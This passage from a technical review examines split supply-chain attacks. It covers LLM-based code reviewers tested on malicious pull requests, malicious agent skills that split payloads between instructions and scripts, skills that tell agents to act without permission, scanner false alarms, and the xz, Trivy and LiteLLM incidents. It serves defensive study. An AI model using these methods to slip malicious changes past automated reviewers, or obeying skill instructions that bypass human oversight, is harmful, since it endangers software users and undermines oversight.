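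Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best and rejected most of the pull requests. Several weaker models rejected fewer than 35% when the description claimed that an earlier review had approved the change or that other software required it. The models were better at catching false claims they could check, such as a mention of new tests that were not in the pull request. GLM-5 approved some changes when told of an earlier approval, but rejected over 80% of the same changes under other descriptions.

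Split attacks can be hard to review because the other half may be in a repository that the reviewer cannot see. An attacker could truthfully explain that a new option in the wrapper is needed for a coming configuration change. A reviewer who can see only the wrapper would have to take the explanation on trust.

The results don't show whether the best models would be useful in practice. Melo and colleagues measured how often the reviewers rejected malicious changes and whether they gave security reasons, but not how often they rejected good changes. A model that rejected everything would get a perfect rejection rate. The two small models' scores are also biased downwards, because the researchers used those models' mistakes to choose the test cases. The researchers say they did not test changes split across several pull requests.

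### Attacks spread over successive pull requests

Wang and colleagues did run that test. They used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to build 208 attacks on ten open-source projects in three steps:

1. The agent wrote the attack as one change, along with a program that exploited it to prove that it worked.
2. The agent divided the attack among two to eight pull requests, usually two or three.
3. The researchers removed each part in turn and checked that the exploit failed while the software still built and passed its tests.

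The last step shows that every part is necessary. Two people also checked that each pull request looked plausible. The researchers then ran six combinations of reviewing software and language model on four versions of each attack. An attack counted as detected if the reviewer correctly identified the planted capability in at least one pull request.

| Model and reviewing software | All in one pull request | Split | Split, with 16 harmless pull requests added | Split, with each part combined with a genuine change |
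|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Copilot Code Review | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Copilot Code Review | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |

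Splitting alone did not make the attacks harder to detect. One likely reason is that the reviewer gets several chances. If an attack has three parts and the reviews are independent, a 34% chance of catching it at each part gives a 71% chance of catching it at least once. The reviewer of the last part can also read the earlier ones, which are already in the repository. Hiding the project's history lowered detection by 4 to 11 percentage points.

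Each part of an attack may also do some harm by itself, unlike in a strict conjunction. In one attack, the first change stopped a website from checking whether the user's password had changed since they marked a browser as trusted. A second change extended how long the site would trust the browser. Together, they let a thief with a stolen browser cookie stay logged in after the owner reset the password. Each change weakened security by itself, which gave a reviewer something to question. The automated reviewer described both changes correctly but took them for deliberate compromises between security and convenience, so it did not flag them. The campaign banner in the help-desk example would give a reviewer even less to question.

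Reviewing recent changes together can detect fewer attacks than reviewing each pull request separately. Wang and colleagues tested both methods with the three reviewing programs, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in each. When the programs reviewed only the attack's changes together, they detected 56% to 67% of cases. When the researchers added 24 harmless pull requests, detection fell to between 16% and 22%. Reviewing the same changes one pull request at a time detected 50% to 60%.

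Part of this gap may exist because one pass over about 27 pull requests is less work than 27 separate reviews. Still, the result suggests that giving a language model every file at once may be a poor way to check a whole deployment. Grouping the components that exchange data and reviewing each group separately would probably work better.

The test has other limits. Both halves of each attack were in the same repository, whereas a wrapper and its configuration may be in different ones. The researchers ran each case only once and did not report a false-alarm rate. They also did not test Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the strongest reviewers in the SEVRA-Bench experiment.

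Another approach is to run the changed program instead of reading it. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that gives a program many automatically generated inputs and checks for signs of a backdoor. In tests on 63 backdoored changes and releases, Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on individual changes and 83% of runs on complete releases. In principle, splitting the malicious code across files does not affect this kind of detection, as long as the tested program includes all of them. But someone has to write test code that feeds inputs to each program, and older test code often gave worse results. For one program, Lily detected backdoored releases in only 39% of runs.

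### Skills that combine instructions with scripts

An agent skill is a package that teaches an AI agent to do a particular task. It contains plain-language instructions in a file called SKILL.md and often scripts for the agent to run. An attacker can split an attack between the instructions and the scripts. For example, the instructions might have the agent save a settings file, and a script could then load that file and steal data.

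In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 98,380 skills from two public registries. They used pattern-matching and a language model to flag 4,287 suspicious ones, then ran each in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. The researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed that 157 were malicious, and the registries removed them all.

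The true number could be higher, because Liu and colleagues did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern and stopped each run after 60 seconds. One attacker produced more than half of the confirmed cases. In another search, reported in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills combined a harmless cover story with a hidden payload.

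Real samples are a poor basis for comparing scanners, because a few attackers produce so many of them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 real malicious skills, 81% of which were published by two accounts. VirusTotal, a service that combines many malware scanners, detected 88% of the 703 skills but only 22% of a broader set of 3,944 malicious skills.

Guo and colleagues used a language model to write most of the broader set as new attacks. They ran each one with a real agent and kept it only if they could confirm the intended behaviour. The set includes 568 split attacks, in which the instructions prepare something that a script then uses. The table gives the share of attacks that four scanner configurations detected and the share of 4,000 popular benign skills that they wrongly flagged.

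| Scanner | Attack in code | Attack in instructions | Split attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 23% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, with a language model | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 16% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 37% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 10% |

This is the best available test of scanners on split attacks, and the split attacks were among the easiest to detect. The scanners that use a language model read the instructions and scripts together. The attacks also left clear traces, such as an instruction to download a file that a script then runs. Even the fixed-rule scanner caught nearly three quarters of them. Sentry, the strongest scanner, detected 97.6% of attacks in the instructions, although Guo and colleagues write that it "collapses" on them. That description fits the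 other scanners better.

The main problem is false alarms. Many useful skills install software, run commands or ask for access tokens, so scanners that look for such actions flag them too. It is also unclear how well the results would hold against an attacker who tested a skill on these scanners before publishing it.

The split attacks were all within one package. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) presents a test in which the harmful behaviour is split across several skills and the scanner receives only one skill at a time.

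### Scanners that read only one half

Guo and colleagues also tested five tools designed to find malicious software packages and six designed to find harmful or manipulative prompts, so each tool addressed only half of the problem. Some flagged very little. The package scanner GuardDog caught 15% of the malicious skills, and the prompt filter Llama Guard 3 caught 13%. Others flagged almost everything. The package scanner OSSGadget caught 97% of the malicious skills but also flagged 90% of the benign ones, and Attention Tracker, which looks for prompt injection, flagged every skill in the test.

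Combining a package scanner with a prompt filter did not solve this. A company that blocks a skill whenever either tool flags it catches more attacks but also gets the false alarms of both. Neither tool checks whether the script does what the instructions say it does. These results don't show how well the package scanners work on the ordinary software packages they were built for.

A detector that reads only part of a skill can still be useful if its developers are open about its limits. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that reads only the instructions and sends suspicious skills to a human reviewer. Its developers say that detecting harm present only in the bundled code requires a separate analysis of the package.

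A scanner can also read the right file but check it for the wrong thing. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined instructions that weaken human oversight, for example by telling an agent to act without permission. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner flagged 1.6% of these instructions and NVIDIA's flagged 28%. Between 23% and 29% of the scanners' alarms were about instructions that strengthened oversight, although the share fell to 13% for Cisco's scanner when it used a language model.

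The researchers then asked the scanners' language model about each skill's effect on oversight, a more specific question than whether the skill was malicious. The F1 score rose to 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best scanner. Braz and colleagues saw a similar effect in people, who found far more flaws once they knew what kind of problem to look for. For split attacks, it may help to ask reviewers what each component could do in combination with the others.

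Many proposed defences have had less testing than this. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and found 660 cases in which a source linked a specific defence to a specific attack. Researchers had directly tested the defence against the attack in only 278 of these cases.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector can seem accurate in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in practice. Suppose one change in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious changes but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million changes:

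- 100 changes are malicious, and the detector catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 changes are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

That is about 111 false alarms for each true one. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, reviewers would need more than 18 hours to find each attack.

This rate of false alarms would overwhelm a site that receives millions of files, but a company might be able to manage it. A company with 5,000 changes a year would get about one false alarm a week and one malicious change every two years. The greater danger is that its reviewers would get used to dismissing alarms, because about 99% would be false.

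The skill scanners would do much worse at this rate of attacks. Sentry's scanner had the highest detection rate in the table above, but it would raise about 2,400 false alarms for each attack it detected. VirusTotal flagged only 4 of the 4,000 benign skills, so it would raise about 46 false alarms for each attack detected, but it would miss 78% of the attacks.

Real searches have the same problem. Liu and colleagues initially flagged 27 skills for each one they confirmed as malicious, even though attacks were more common there, at about one skill in 600. After they ran the flagged skills, about five were left to review by hand for each confirmed case. A second check like this is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, but every extra stage can also discard real attacks.

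Checking combinations of components makes false alarms more frequent. In a deployment with 40 components, a tool that examined all 780 pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about eight false alarms each time it ran.

### Files that reviewers seldom read

These studies mostly concern source code and instructions, which people can at least read. Other files are harder to review. A configuration change may look like an ordinary choice between permitted values. A prompt change looks like a wording edit, so the person who approves it may have no security training. Generated files can be thousands of lines long, and reviewers usually assume that they match the source. Regenerating the file and comparing the two versions would be safer than trying to read it.

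Binary test data is especially hard to review because it is often corrupt on purpose. A compression library, for example, needs damaged archives to test how it handles errors. The attacker behind the xz backdoor took advantage of this by hiding malicious code in test files.

No controlled study appears to have compared how carefully people review these files with how carefully they review source code. Melo and colleagues cite earlier research in which vulnerabilities became harder to find as a change spread over more files and directories, but that is only indirect evidence. Reviewers can also have trouble with files they do read. In an experiment in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), people with computer science degrees examined training data for a model that processes code and could not tell poisoned examples from normal ones.

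*MMSkillRisk* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid malicious instructions in the images of 36 skills. Five automated scanners flagged at most 11% of these skills, and most of their alarms were about content also present in the clean versions. The scanners mainly examined text and code, so they were unlikely to find the attack.

Hugging Face's focus on pickle left a similar gap in 2024. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes how other model formats can also carry malicious code. For instance, an attacker can put a command in an ONNX model's metadata and supply a separate script that reads and runs it. A scanner that checked only for pickle would miss the command, and a reviewer who read only the script would not see what command it would run.

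## Incidents in which the reviewed source code was clean

Careful review of source code doesn't protect users if the file they install differs from that source. Attackers exploited this gap in xz Utils in 2024 and in Trivy and LiteLLM in March 2026. In all three cases, a reviewer could have read every line of program code on the project's main branch without finding the malware. The xz backdoor is the clearest known example of a real attack split across components.

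### xz Utils: a build script and two test files

xz Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of most Linux systems. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone until someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Jia Tan gradually gained Collin's trust and was publishing official releases by March 2023. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

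Like many older projects, xz published each release as an archive that contained the source code and some build scripts generated by standard tools. Linux distributions normally built their packages from the archive, so a file could reach users without ever being in the repository. The attack took four steps:

1. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added binary test files to the public repository. Two of them contained the backdoor in disguised form.
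2. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its archive included an altered copy of a standard build script, which was not in the repository.
3. When a distribution built the package, the altered script extracted hidden scripts from the test files, and these extracted a piece of compiled code.
4. The build added this code to liblzma.

The target was the OpenSSH server, which lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma, but some distributions had modified the server to report its status to another system program, and this change also loaded liblzma. On those systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands without a valid login. OpenSSH's developers could not have found the backdoor by reviewing their own code, which contained neither the modification nor the library.

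The altered script added the backdoor only when a Debian or RPM package was being built for 64-bit Linux on Intel-compatible processors, with particular build tools. A programmer who compiled the same archive by hand would normally have got a clean library. The finished code also checked that it was running inside the SSH server and that nobody appeared to be debugging it. Even a tester with the right server could not have triggered the backdoor by guessing, because it ran only commands signed with the attacker's key. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor for classifiers has the same protection.

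Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. While measuring database performance on a Debian test system, he noticed that failed SSH logins were using a lot of processor time. He reported publicly on 29 March 2024 that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library, up from 0.3. He also remembered odd errors from a memory-checking tool some weeks earlier. He traced both problems to liblzma and then to the archive. The backdoor had been in public releases for five weeks and had reached several test versions of Linux distributions, but few stable ones.

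### What other checks would have shown for xz

Reviewers of the repository could see that new test files had been added, but not what was in them. According to a note in the test directory, many of the files had been made by hand and had no better source code. Such a note was normal for a compression project. If the project had required a second reviewer, that person would probably have approved Jia Tan's test files.

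The archive's signature was valid. Jia Tan had signed it as an official maintainer, so verifying the signature confirmed the publisher but revealed no problem.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script among many harmless differences. Release archives of this kind routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, and an unaltered copy of this script would have been one of them, so a reviewer who only listed the extra files would have had little reason to pick it out. Comparing the script with the original from the project that supplies it would have shown the added lines, as would regenerating the archive from the repository on a clean machine with known tool versions.

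The xz test files were identical in the repository and the release tarball, so comparing the two would not have flagged them. As with secret sharing, reviewers needed to inspect the code that reassembled the hidden data. The lines added to the build script were deliberately hard to read, but a build script that decodes a damaged test file would look suspicious even on its own. xz was therefore a split attack and not a strict conjunction.

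A reproducible build gives identical bytes each time it is repeated from the same inputs. It would not have helped if the input was the archive, because a second distribution building the package independently would have obtained the same backdoored library. Building from the repository would have left the backdoor out, because nothing there activated the test files. However, Jia Tan could also write to the repository and, if all distributions had built from it, could have put the script there, where anyone who read the changes could have seen it.

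### Trivy: malicious source added during the build

Trivy, a program from Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically on their build servers, where it can often reach passwords and access tokens (credentials that let programs log in to other services).

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole a powerful token. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers returned on 19 March. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the official advisory, suggests that they may have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

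Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, reconstructs what they did next from the commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a repository:

1. They prepared a false version of "checkout", the standard GitHub program that copies a project's source code to the build machine.
2. They made a commit to Trivy that changed two workflow files. The release process would now use the false checkout program and skip a validation step.
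3. They labelled this commit as version 0.69.4, which started Trivy's official release process.
4. The false checkout program downloaded malicious source files from a server whose address was a misspelling of Aqua's. The build service compiled them and published the result through Trivy's usual channels.

The workflow commit looked like routine maintenance. It carried the name of a real Trivy developer and a message about fixing a reference to the checkout program. It also changed many quotation marks, which made the important lines harder to spot. The commit identified the fake program by its full hash. Security guides recommend using full hashes because an attacker can move a version label to different code but can't change the code behind a hash. However, a hash doesn't show that the code is genuine.

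A reviewer who saw only the workflow file would have had to look up the hash to find anything malicious. The false program downloaded code from a misspelt address, which should have been easy to recognise. GitHub also puts a warning on commits that aren't on any of a repository's branches, and *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) shows this warning on related commits from the same attack. This was therefore another split attack in the loose sense. The attackers pushed the commit with stolen credentials and didn't ask anyone to approve it, so the incident isn't evidence of how well reviewers would have done.

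### Clean builds from the same version

The commit labelled 0.69.4 contained Trivy's ordinary program code. Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on Macs, compiled that code itself, so its program was clean despite having the same version number as the malicious one. Proulx, a specialist, had assumed that a malicious release must have malicious source code and at first reported that Homebrew had distributed the backdoor. Proulx corrected the report after another researcher pointed out the mistake.

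A user who checked the main branch, or the program code behind the 0.69.4 tag, would have found nothing wrong. According to GitHub's advisory, the attackers also committed malicious code to a branch for version 0.70.0, but they never managed to release that version.

An independent rebuild could have exposed the difference, much as Wheeler's test does with a second compiler. Homebrew had in effect done the rebuild, but nobody compared its output with Aqua's. The comparison would have worked only if Trivy's build was reproducible and both sides used the same settings.

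Signatures were probably of little use here. The official release process built the malicious program, so any signature it produced in the usual way would have named the right organisation. The advisory lists a signature among the files for the malicious container image but does not mention whether it was valid. It tells users checking version 0.69.2 to confirm both the signer and that the signing date was before the attack. The build also exposed the key Aqua had used since 2019 to sign RPM packages, according to Proulx, so the attackers could have signed further packages in Aqua's name.

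Provenance has a similar limit. After the attack, Aqua Security promised build records for all future releases (*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation*, 2026). A record for 0.69.4 could have accurately named Trivy's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build service. A policy that checked only those three would have accepted the malicious program. A policy that also required the commit to be on the main branch could have rejected it.

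Proulx argues that a rule requiring signed commits would have blocked the attack, because both false commits were unsigned. This is true of the attack as it happened, but Proulx also thinks the token stolen in February probably had some administrator rights. If the attackers had similar rights in March, they might have been able to turn the rule off.

### Version labels that moved

The attackers also altered trivy-action, a small program that many projects use to run Trivy and select by version tag. They moved 76 of its 77 tags to new commits, which changed the code for projects that had already chosen those tags. In each new commit, a script stole credentials and then ran the normal Trivy scan, so users got the results they expected.

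A project that had reviewed version 0.33 in January would therefore have run different code in March, with no change to its own files. Aqua Security explains that the attackers copied the author, date and message of each original commit. The forgeries still contained contradictions. For example, a commit dated 2021 was built on one from March 2026, and the copies lacked the originals' signatures. Anyone who examined the history could have noticed this, but a build server that follows a label runs the code it points to without checking the history.

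Selecting trivy-action by its hash protected most users, but not those who had selected a version from before April 2025. Those versions loaded another program, setup-trivy, by its label. A project using one of them ran the trivy-action code it had approved, but that code then loaded a malicious setup-trivy, which stole credentials. Checking trivy-action alone would not have found the malicious code.

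Aqua Security reports that the Trivy team identified the attack at about 20:38 UTC, roughly three hours after it began, but does not explain how. Two security companies say their monitoring detected signs of the attack. Proulx's company, Boost Security, noticed an automated account deleting labels and publishing releases in an unusual pattern. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells a tool that records which servers a build contacts, and the tool flagged connections to the misspelt address in several projects. Neither method required anyone to recognise the malicious code. Both companies are describing their own products, but StepSecurity's records for one of the affected projects are public.

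### LiteLLM: two releases with no matching source

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call more than 100 language-model services through one interface. A help-desk assistant like the one in the earlier example might use it to send each question to a model. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python libraries.

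Each LiteLLM package contained all the malware it needed to start stealing credentials, so the harmful code itself was not split. In version 1.82.7, the malware was in a file that ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a second file that ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. Anyone who opened either package could have found the added code, but reviewing the public repository would not have revealed it because the attackers never put it there.

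Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* points out that the repository also had no version labels for the two releases. An automatic check for a matching label would have raised an alarm immediately. So would comparing the package with the repository, which seems practical for LiteLLM. After the attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 container images that the developers had compared with the corresponding commits, and all 40 matched. However, the developers already knew which commits to compare, and they don't explain how they treated files that the packaging process generates.

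The discovery again began with a slow computer. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was investigating why his laptop had frozen. A code editor on it had started a tool that depended on LiteLLM, which caused version 1.82.8 to be installed six minutes after its upload. FutureSearch (2026) published his conversation with Claude Code, which began as a routine attempt to find the cause and ended in an analysis of the malware. The laptop had been running about 11,000 processes, probably because of a bug in the attack. The malicious file ran whenever Python started, but it also started Python, which ran the file again.

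*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, suggests that without this bug the malware could have gone undetected for days or weeks. That is plausible but hard to test. Many security researchers were already looking for victims of the Trivy attack, and the attackers had posted a Telegram message that morning announcing another large attack.

The accounts also differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible, because PyPI runs the index and did not receive its first report of malware until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

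Users' reports were important, and the attackers tried to suppress them. They had taken over the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive and used it to close a public warning an hour after it appeared. Other accounts then buried the discussion in messages of thanks. Boost Security counted 293 such messages among 334 comments. PyPI received 13 reports through its own reporting system, which the attackers did not control.

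### The dispute over the stolen credentials

LiteLLM's developers believe that the attackers obtained the credentials for the upload through Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that their build service ran Trivy without pinning its version. All build steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, so a malicious version of Trivy could have read them during a security scan.

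Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, state as fact that LiteLLM was compromised through Trivy. They report that LiteLLM's build installed the newest Trivy through apt, a standard Linux package installer, and so downloaded the malicious version 0.69.4. They show the installation command but no record of a build that downloaded that version. PyPI's report also names Trivy as the source, without giving evidence.

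Build logs reviewed by Boost Security show that apt had installed the clean version of Trivy, 0.69.3, in every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use trivy-action, which ruled out the moved labels as the source. Boost Security still treats Trivy as its working hypothesis, but thinks the malicious version more likely arrived as a direct download or a container image, perhaps on a developer's own computer.

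The logs are the best public evidence on the apt route, but they don't quite rule it out. GitHub's advisory confirms that apt packages of 0.69.4 were malicious and gives an exposure period of about three hours on 19 March. A build that ran during those hours but was not in the sample could have installed one. Someone with access to all the logs could settle this fairly easily, and LiteLLM has hired the security company Mandiant to confirm the source.

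The evidence that the same group carried out both attacks is stronger. The attackers left the same name in both, and at least 72% of the accounts that flooded the LiteLLM discussion had also flooded the one about Trivy. This makes Trivy a likely source of the credentials, but a group that steals passwords on a large scale could have obtained them elsewhere.

How the attackers obtained the credentials matters less for detection than how they used them. They uploaded the two package versions directly to PyPI, outside LiteLLM's normal release process. That process therefore had no record of either version, which was itself a warning sign.

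### Whether required provenance would have blocked the upload

PyPI would have blocked this upload if it had accepted LiteLLM releases only from the official release workflow. Its Trusted Publishing feature provides most of what is needed to enforce such a rule. A project names a workflow that may publish its releases, and the workflow receives a short-lived credential, so the project doesn't have to store a long-lived password where a scanner could steal it. The project must also delete its old credentials, or a thief can continue to use them.

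Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes how the same feature lets the workflow sign the release through Sigstore under its own identity. A user can then check which workflow published the package without having to trust PyPI.

LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack. Before that, it published from CircleCI, which PyPI does not list as a supported build service, so its genuine releases would have had no Trusted Publishing attestations. A company that required them would have rejected the malicious 1.82.7, but also the harmless 1.82.6 and every earlier version. To use LiteLLM at all, the company would have had to make an exception, which would have let the malicious versions in. A tool that raised an alarm only when a project stopped supplying attestations would also have missed them.

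Requiring provenance would have stopped the March attack, but the attackers might still have published the malware another way. They controlled an account with extensive rights over LiteLLM's repository and could perhaps have made the official workflow publish it. Attackers had done this to the image-recognition library Ultralytics in 2024, and LiteLLM's own pipeline published a malicious release in October 2026, according to Jensen and Wang in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

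LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it installed fixed versions of its libraries. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations used whichever version was newest, and it recommends waiting before installing a new release, for example for three days. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions and Trivy 0.69.4, which were all gone within hours, but not the xz backdoor, which took five weeks to find. Waiting also works only if someone else installs the new version first and notices a problem.

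### How the attacks came to light

| Incident | Where the parts were | Checks that would have found nothing | What exposed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils, 2024 | Build script in the release archive; hidden code in test files | Reading the source code; verifying the archive's signature | An engineer investigating slow logins |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Workflow files; a false checkout program; malicious source on an outside server | Reading the program code for version 0.69.4 | Aqua has not explained; outside monitors flagged unusual releases and network connections |
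| LiteLLM, March 2026 | All in the package on PyPI | Reading the public repository | An engineer investigating a frozen laptop |

This table doesn't show that performance problems are a reliable way to detect attacks. Freund and McMahon found attacks that slowed their computers down. If other attackers avoided causing a slowdown, their attacks may still be running, unreported. The three known cases therefore can't show what share of attacks people discover or how long a typical attack lasts.

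Selecting successful attacks also creates a bias in the other direction, making review and signatures look weaker than they are. If a reviewer rejects a suspicious build script, or an installer refuses a package with the wrong signer, the attempt usually ends there and rarely becomes a famous incident.

None of the three incidents was a strict conjunction, since at least one part of each contained something a reader could have recognised as malicious. Attackers may not have needed anything more elaborate, because stolen credentials and unread build scripts work so well. Strict conjunctions may also exist undetected.

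## Incidents in which the official pipeline published the malware

After the March attack bypassed LiteLLM's release process, the project tightened the process so that only its own pipeline could publish a release. On 21 October 2026, that pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version, 1.107.0, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges. A rule that accepted only releases from the official workflow would have blocked the March versions but allowed 1.107.0.

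### The defences LiteLLM added after March

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the protections in place by October. The project ran its releases from a private repository and published them to PyPI through Trusted Publishing. It signed its container images and fixed their version labels so that nobody could move a label to a different image. Publishing also required an account that worked only from one laptop in LiteLLM's office.

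These measures closely matched the March attack. Dholakia and Jaff had explained that signing would protect users if someone published files with stolen registry credentials, altered the stored files, or moved a version label after a release. In each case, the malicious file comes from outside the pipeline and lacks the right signature. Signing does not protect against an attacker who can control what the pipeline builds.

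### From a leaked key to a malicious release

Jensen and Wang, who work for LiteLLM, published the project's root-cause report on 23 October. They describe these steps:

1. On 27 May, a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the keys it needed to revoke. It never revoked the master key.
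2. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that its agents used. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.
3. The attacker added commits to branches of internal repositories. These started workflows that collected stored secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker proposed a change to the repository that handles releases, so that it would fetch the source code from somewhere else. The proposal did not get the approval it needed. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change anyway.
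5. On 21 October, the attacker triggered the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

The exposed key worked for four and a half months before the attacker used it, and the attacker then had an owner's rights for 11 days before publishing anything. The agents needed only enough access to propose changes, so a restricted token would have limited the damage considerably. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not when a program uses the type of token the attacker stole.

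In step 4, an approval rule blocked the malicious change. Jensen and Wang attribute this to tight limits on who could approve a change. They do not report that anyone read the proposal and recognised it as malicious, so this step is weak evidence about whether human reviewers can detect such changes.

This was only loosely a split attack. The altered workflow fetched code from a repository that contained the malware. Both the workflow and that repository looked suspicious to anyone who knew the official repository's name, but users could not have read the release workflow because it was in a private repository.

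### An approval rule relaxed for the week

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and the office-laptop account to approve it. Earlier that week, it had temporarily relaxed this rule to send customers bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them.

The release on 21 October therefore satisfied the rule in force, which required two authorised accounts, but the same attacker controlled both. Requiring two accounts is a good substitute for requiring two people only while nobody can steal both accounts' tokens. Here the attacker had collected the tokens from the same organisation's build secrets, so the second approval added little protection.

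Under the normal rule, the attacker would have needed the laptop or a way to bypass the rule. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have been enough, since an owner can change or remove the rule. They think the attacker used separate identities to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit log. Relaxing the rule probably made the attack harder to notice, but the attack may have been possible anyway.

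The same weakness affects any check whose settings are stored with the code it protects. If LiteLLM had added a third approver or an automatic comparison of source addresses, an owner could have switched that off too. An alert sent to someone outside GitHub whenever a restriction is removed would be harder to suppress, but that person would have to be awake to act on it, and the malicious release appeared at about 4:40 a.m. Pacific time.

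### What the signature and the source tag showed

The pipeline signed 1.107.0 as usual, so the signature did not help detect the malware. LiteLLM's release notes for an earlier version describe how to check a container image using the project's public key and cosign, Sigstore's signing tool. A successful check reports that the signed claims are valid and that the signature matches the key. Neither result depends on which repository the code came from, so a user who followed these instructions in October would presumably have accepted the malicious image.

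The notes also include a more convenient command that fetches the public key from the release's own tag, with a warning that this relies on GitHub's tag protection rules. The attacker had the rights to change those rules and could perhaps have replaced the key for anyone using this command, but didn't need to because the real pipeline signed the malware.

PyPI's check had a similar result. Trusted Publishing confirms that an upload comes from the workflow the project has registered, and this upload did. PyPI does not check whether that workflow has started building somebody else's code.

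IT-Administrator reports that the source tag for 1.107.0 in the official repository was clean. A program that only checked for a matching tag would have caught the March versions but missed 1.107.0. A user who reviewed the tagged code would have read genuine LiteLLM code that the pipeline had not used for the release.

Comparing the package with the tag would still have exposed the malware. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that the attacker did not change the application's code but added three files to the package. At least some of these files ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. PyPI offered the version in seven builds for different operating systems, and compiled parts can make such comparisons difficult, but a simple list of contents should have revealed the three unexpected files, two of which were in places that Python reads automatically.

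### Berri-AI and BerriAI

The build records for the malicious container image did show where the code had come from. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that they listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, with a hyphen, whereas the official LiteLLM repository belongs to the account BerriAI.

The provenance record was accurate, so most automatic checks would have accepted it. A verifier can confirm that a record exists, describes this image and has not been altered since the build, but a record naming the wrong repository can pass all three tests. A person glancing at the record might also have accepted it, because the two names are so similar.

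To detect the mismatch from the record, a verifier needed a policy that named the correct source. The relevant part could have been a single line requiring the source to be BerriAI/litellm. A character-by-character comparison would have rejected the image because of the hyphen in the recorded name.

The user might not even have needed to write the name down. If the record for the previous version, 1.106.2, named the official repository, a verifier that compared each new version with earlier ones would have detected the change.

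However, the policy would have had to check which source code the build used. Provenance can identify both that source and the workflow that ran the build. LiteLLM's real release workflow ran this build, so a policy that checked only the workflow or the signer would have accepted the image. This mistake is easy to make because many projects keep the workflow and the source in the same repository, so the same repository name identifies both. LiteLLM had separated them as part of its improvements after March.

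Who applies the policy also matters. The attacker could have disabled a check inside LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, but not one that a help-desk company ran on its own servers before installing the image. The company would have needed the expected name from a trustworthy source, ideally well before the attack.

No user appears to have reported that such a policy blocked 1.107.0. Some companies may still have had one, since they would have had little reason to announce that their installer had refused an image. But LiteLLM's published instructions told users how to check only the signature, not the source. At least some users probably did check signatures, because when LiteLLM released one image of version 1.86.0 unsigned, it warned that anyone who verified images before deployment would be unable to upgrade to it. These users were the most likely to check the October image, and they would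 have found its signature valid.

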